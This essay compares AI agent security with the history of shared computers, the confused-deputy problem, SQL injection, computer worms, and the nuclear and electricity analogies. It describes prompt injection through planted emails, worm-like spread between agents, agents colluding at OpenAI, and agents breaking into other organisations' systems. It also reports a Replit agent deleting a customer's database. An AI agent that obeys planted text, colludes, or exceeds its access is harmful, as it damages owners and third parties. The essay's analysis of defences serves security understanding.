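| HAE claim about groups | Laboratory evidence | Field evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents collude | Fraud simulations | Strong: two groups of agents at OpenAI |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Morris II, Agent Smith and *AgentWorm* | Attempts on Moltbook, but no documented epidemic |
| Local failures bring down whole networks | Simulated networks and breakdowns in test systems | Weak: agents' traffic overloaded OpenAI's package server |
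| Group risks differ from the sum of individual risks | Collective bias in the naming game | Moderate: joint achievements during the Hugging Face incident |

The server failure, listed in collusion.wiki's timeline for early July, is the closest of these cases to a systemic collapse. But ordinary programs overload servers too, and OpenAI rebuilt this one. The evidence for collusion has grown much stronger since Zhang and colleagues published their framework in March. It supports a change in kind in one respect, because agents working together did things that none could do alone. The evidence for infection still comes from laboratory demonstrations, and the same mathematics describes how older computer worms spread.

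A comparison group would strengthen the case for emergence. OpenAI ran several agents on the same tasks, and many agents in the test never used the message board. Comparing users and non-users of the board on the same task would show how much the group added to what each agent was already inclined and able to do.

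## Do more recent histories predict agent security better?

Computers went through a sequence closer to the HAE levels than anything in prehistory. In the 1950s a computer usually ran one job at a time. In the 1960s many people began to share a single machine, and over the following decades the machines joined networks. The engineers involved left dated reports describing causes that operate in software, so their experience should be better evidence about agents than the history of stone tools.

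### When strangers began to share a computer

Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. One day in the mid-1960s, an early time-sharing system at MIT accidentally showed a list of all the users' passwords to everyone who logged in. Its text editor gave its temporary file the same name every time, which was harmless while only one person was editing in a directory. The same editor became unsafe when two administrators worked at the same moment, one on the password file and the other on the daily greeting, and the computer saved the passwords as the greeting.

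Engineers soon warned of deliberate attacks too. In 1970 a US Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware, of the research organisation RAND, reported that no existing technology could protect secrets on a machine open to users without security clearance. In a 1972 study for the Air Force, James Anderson proposed a remedy called the reference monitor, a small mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to read or change data. Programs would be unable to bypass or alter it, and it would be simple enough to test thoroughly.

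This idea applies well to agents. The program that runs an agent's tool calls can act as a reference monitor because it sits outside the model, so no wording in an email can make it ignore a 700-euro limit. But Anderson's monitor also had to identify whose request it was checking, which is harder with an agent. The monitor could distinguish one user's program from another's, but that does not show whether the woman or a planted email prompted her agent's payment.

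### Hardy's compiler and its successors

Norm Hardy ran into a version of this problem around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let a compiler overwrite billing records because the compiler had a special licence to write in its own folder, which it needed for its usage statistics. Hardy (1988) calls his account in *The Confused Deputy* "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

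The obvious fixes fail because each creates a new problem. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own folder, but somebody might have a good reason to put output there. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but then programmers would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to state which it was using.

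Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

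Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. Once the woman has chosen a flight, for example, her agent could receive a payment token that works only for that airline and that price. Like the compiler, an agent gets its authority from two sources, so this should help. But the compiler needed only two files, both known in advance, whereas the woman wants her agent to find a hotel on its own. A capability broad enough to cover any suitable hotel would also let the agent book the wrong one.

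SQL injection, a later attack, is closer still to prompt injection. From the late 1990s, attackers typed commands in the database language SQL into web forms, and poorly written websites inserted the text into their own commands and ran it. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this attack, because both exploit programs that mix instructions with other people's text. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

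### Worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It exploited flaws in two common programs and guessed weak passwords. Many users had also arranged for a login on one computer to open their accounts on others, and the program used this to spread.

Morris apparently did not intend to damage anything. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but he expected administrators to fake that signal, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and machines filled up with copies until they stopped working. The usual estimate, which was partly guesswork, is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

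Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and coordinate responses. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine under a 1986 computer crime law.

The worm could run on only two types of computer, which used related versions of the Unix operating system. Agents that share a model also share weaknesses, and they may trust one another's messages as those computers trusted one another's logins. The comparison fails when it comes to repair. Programmers found the flaws the worm exploited within days and removed them by changing a little code. A developer can train a model to resist planted instructions, but cannot remove the weakness by correcting a line of code.

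Email worms relied on people to open them. In March 1999 Melissa arrived as a Word document from someone the recipient knew, and opening it sent copies to the first 50 entries in the recipient's address book. By the *kp* formula for contagion among agents, such a worm grows if more than one recipient in 50 opens the document. ILOVEYOU, which posed as a love letter in May 2000, went to the whole address book, overwrote files and reached much of the world within a day. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped their case against the suspected author because no law there covered what he was accused of doing.

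Agents could spread a harmful message in the same way, by exploiting the trust between colleagues. No one would need to open an attachment, since an agent may read every email that arrives. One of Microsoft's remedies also applies to agents. In 2000 the company changed its email program, Outlook, to ask the user before another program could send mail or read the address book, much as an agent asks for approval. The other remedy, blocking attachments that can run as programs, does not apply, because an email program can recognise those files by their type, while any sentence might work as an instruction to an agent.

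These dangers surprised many people. According to Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), the internet's designers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start, but few foresaw risks to human safety or national security. Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's risks are hard to see while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become expensive.

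In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw a more hopeful lesson from the same period. Governments did not restrict access to computers or the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, automated their testing, and improved browsers and operating systems. Tools that find flaws automatically have long outperformed unaided people. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems.

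Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a period they call brief, but it lasted for years. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims in ten minutes, and Microsoft did not turn on the Windows firewall by default until 2004, more than five years after Melissa and nearly sixteen after Morris. The history supports their view that better defences can work without a ban, but it suggests that companies may not build those defences until attacks have done a lot of damage.

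### Does slow adoption leave time for safeguards?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense of being comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, persuading individuals or firms to use them, and the wider spread of use through society. A method can improve overnight, but each of the other steps has its own speed limit. One of their examples is the slow electrification of factories.

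Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had spotted the problem first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep organisations cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

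Their argument that this caution leaves time for safeguards runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, not while a company is developing it.
2. Organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it a factory.
3. In the meantime, engineers can adapt controls they already have. They can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs.
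4. Customers and regulators will punish companies that are careless.

They support the last step by comparing four makers of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, had the best safety record and did best commercially. Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits. Four companies are a small sample, and blame is unusually clear after a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the companies caused. Agents may be more like social media. A successful prompt injection can leave no sign in the agent's reply, so a customer may never learn that a competitor's agent would have been safer.

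The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically right, because a slow start does not guarantee slow growth later, as epidemics show. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that their argument rests on why the effects are slow. If hospitals, laws and habits are the bottleneck, a more capable model will not remove it.

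Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, thinks the disagreement depends on whether AI can improve itself. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement would not overcome obstacles outside the system, and that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. The second claim is now less convincing than the first, because METR has since found that models are rapidly getting better at AI research.

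The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger, because AI can acquire abilities that even its developers did not expect. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their case on misuse never depended on slow adoption. An attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. This limits the comparison with electricity, because slow adoption may leave time to prevent accidents but not attacks.

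People also disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with hundreds of millions of users within a year or two. Personal computers took nearly two decades to reach about 10 per cent of the world's population. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

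Hours are the better guide to AI's economic effects, but neither number measures exposure to attack. Someone who uses an agent for ten minutes a week may leave it connected to their email all week. A more useful measure for security would be how many agents have standing access to accounts and how much they can do there without approval.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The economy has changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thompson noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment was rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Some products also launched with safeguards, such as the rule that a dot's owner must approve every purchase. But only about two years after companies began marketing the first agents widely, an ordinary subscription included one with access to its owner's email and a way to pay.

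The incidents of July 2026 are harder to reconcile with their argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no hospital or bank had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents with a route to the internet already counts as putting them to use. That would save the first step of their argument but weaken the second, since customers' caution cannot slow what a developer does in its own laboratory. Their practical advice fared better. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the agents had been cut off from the internet, which is the kind of restriction the two recommend.

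Rapid progress in AI does not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they do not predict that capabilities will stall. This is consistent, but it means that only what happens after people start using AI could refute their view. Makrehchi proposes relevant tests, such as whether harm grows faster than oversight can reduce it, and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Continuing incidents that never become a catastrophe would not neatly fit either side's expectations. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers that a real possibility as agents spread, and argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits that remain after accounting for the damage.

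### What the nuclear comparison captures

Makrehchi thinks people should see AI as at once a risk like nuclear technology, a transformation like the Industrial Revolution, and a continuation of fifty years of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. Nuclear technology resembles AI in its consequences, since both have peaceful and military uses and a rare failure in either could be catastrophic and irreversible. But they spread differently. A bomb requires rare materials and complicated plants, whereas once somebody releases a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), anyone can copy them cheaply.

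Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments have had the most success when they could control something physical. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Inspectors could look for uranium, test explosions and missiles.

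Controls on encryption worked badly by comparison. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for two decades, but determined users abroad got it anyway. Companies also built weak "export-grade" options into their products, which left security holes long after the restrictions ended. Vermeer links this to flaws that researchers found in emergency-service radios as late as 2023.

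The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips the way uranium is controlled. Such controls might affect who can build a powerful model, but they would not protect the owner of a finished agent from a planted email.

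Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not to build unsafe power stations, because an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens and turns the public there against the technology. The comparison fits the Replit agent that deleted a Replit customer's database, but not the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems, because those developers' mistakes also harmed others.

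Hatz defends the comparison with nuclear weapons on other grounds. She argues that it can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which policies are unlikely to work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She describes a model of technology races in which Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner. This concept applies directly to agents. For example, if better training halves the chance that an attack on an agent succeeds, and owners respond by giving agents access to three times as much money, expected losses rise by half if nothing else changes (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

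### How a comparison steers policy

Officials have to choose rules before they know which analogy is most accurate, and the analogy they use can affect those rules. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023) and noted what each tends to emphasise. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it, or what side effects it has. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) places his review among a growing number of attempts to classify such analogies.

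An official who thinks of AI as a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, will tend to notice rivalry between states and the spread of dangerous technology. One who thinks of it as "the new electricity" will focus on industry, jobs and inequality. Maas also lists AI as a "vulnerable attack surface", which directs attention to hacking and deceptive inputs. The same Lisbon agent might therefore lead one ministry to restrict chip exports, another to pay for retraining and a third to require spending limits, which is the only one of these measures that would protect the woman's money.

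Comparisons have influenced policy before. Maas describes how the American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a place where wars happen, like land or sea. This helped expand the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of a new command. But a metaphor does not determine policy by itself. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", though tougher policing was the more popular choice in both groups.

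The three-revolutions analogy belongs with what Maas calls "revolutionary technology", a comparison that emphasises effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. That may persuade a government to take agents seriously, but it gives little guidance on whether an agent should be able to send an email without asking.

### The comparisons against the record

The table shows what a reader in early 2023, before agents were widely sold, might have expected from each comparison. Nobody wrote these expectations down as a set at the time, so they are reconstructions, and hindsight makes it tempting to select the parts of each history that came true. The first row is especially artificial because Zhang and colleagues did not publish their framework until 2026.

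The history of computer security predicts agent security best, and some evidence suggests this is not just hindsight. In 2022 Willison recognised that prompt injection resembled SQL injection. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues drew on computer security to warn that planted text could steal data through programs built on language models, and that it could spread like a worm. Testers have since confirmed both, although the worms have so far spread only in laboratories. Agents are themselves programs with accounts, permissions and network connections, so this success is not very surprising. The history fails mainly as a guide to fixes, because the remedies for several of the old attacks do not work on language models.

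| Comparison | What a reader in early 2023 might have expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three revolutions | Separate waves of problems: first with thinking and memory, then with tools, then with groups | Partly. Attacks on memory and tools appeared together; research on groups came slightly later |
| Shared computers | Trouble once strangers' material reaches the same system as the user's, and a need for checks outside the model | Yes. Prompt injection became the best-known attack, and developers added permission limits and approvals |
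| Hardy's compiler | Outsiders misuse an agent's legitimate permissions | Yes, repeatedly in tests |
| SQL injection | Planted text works as a command, until programmers find a reliable fix | The attack worked, but there is no reliable fix |
| Computer worms | A large outbreak, followed by new emergency institutions | Laboratory demonstrations, but no documented epidemic among agents |
| Electricity | Slow adoption, with time to add safeguards before serious harm | Mixed. Economic effects were slow, but serious incidents occurred in developers' own tests |
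| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, control through scarce materials and a small chance of catastrophe | No catastrophe. Control of materials had no bearing on planted text or excessive permissions |
| Nuclear power | Accidents that mainly hurt whoever runs the system | Only sometimes. In the worst cases, agents broke into other organisations |
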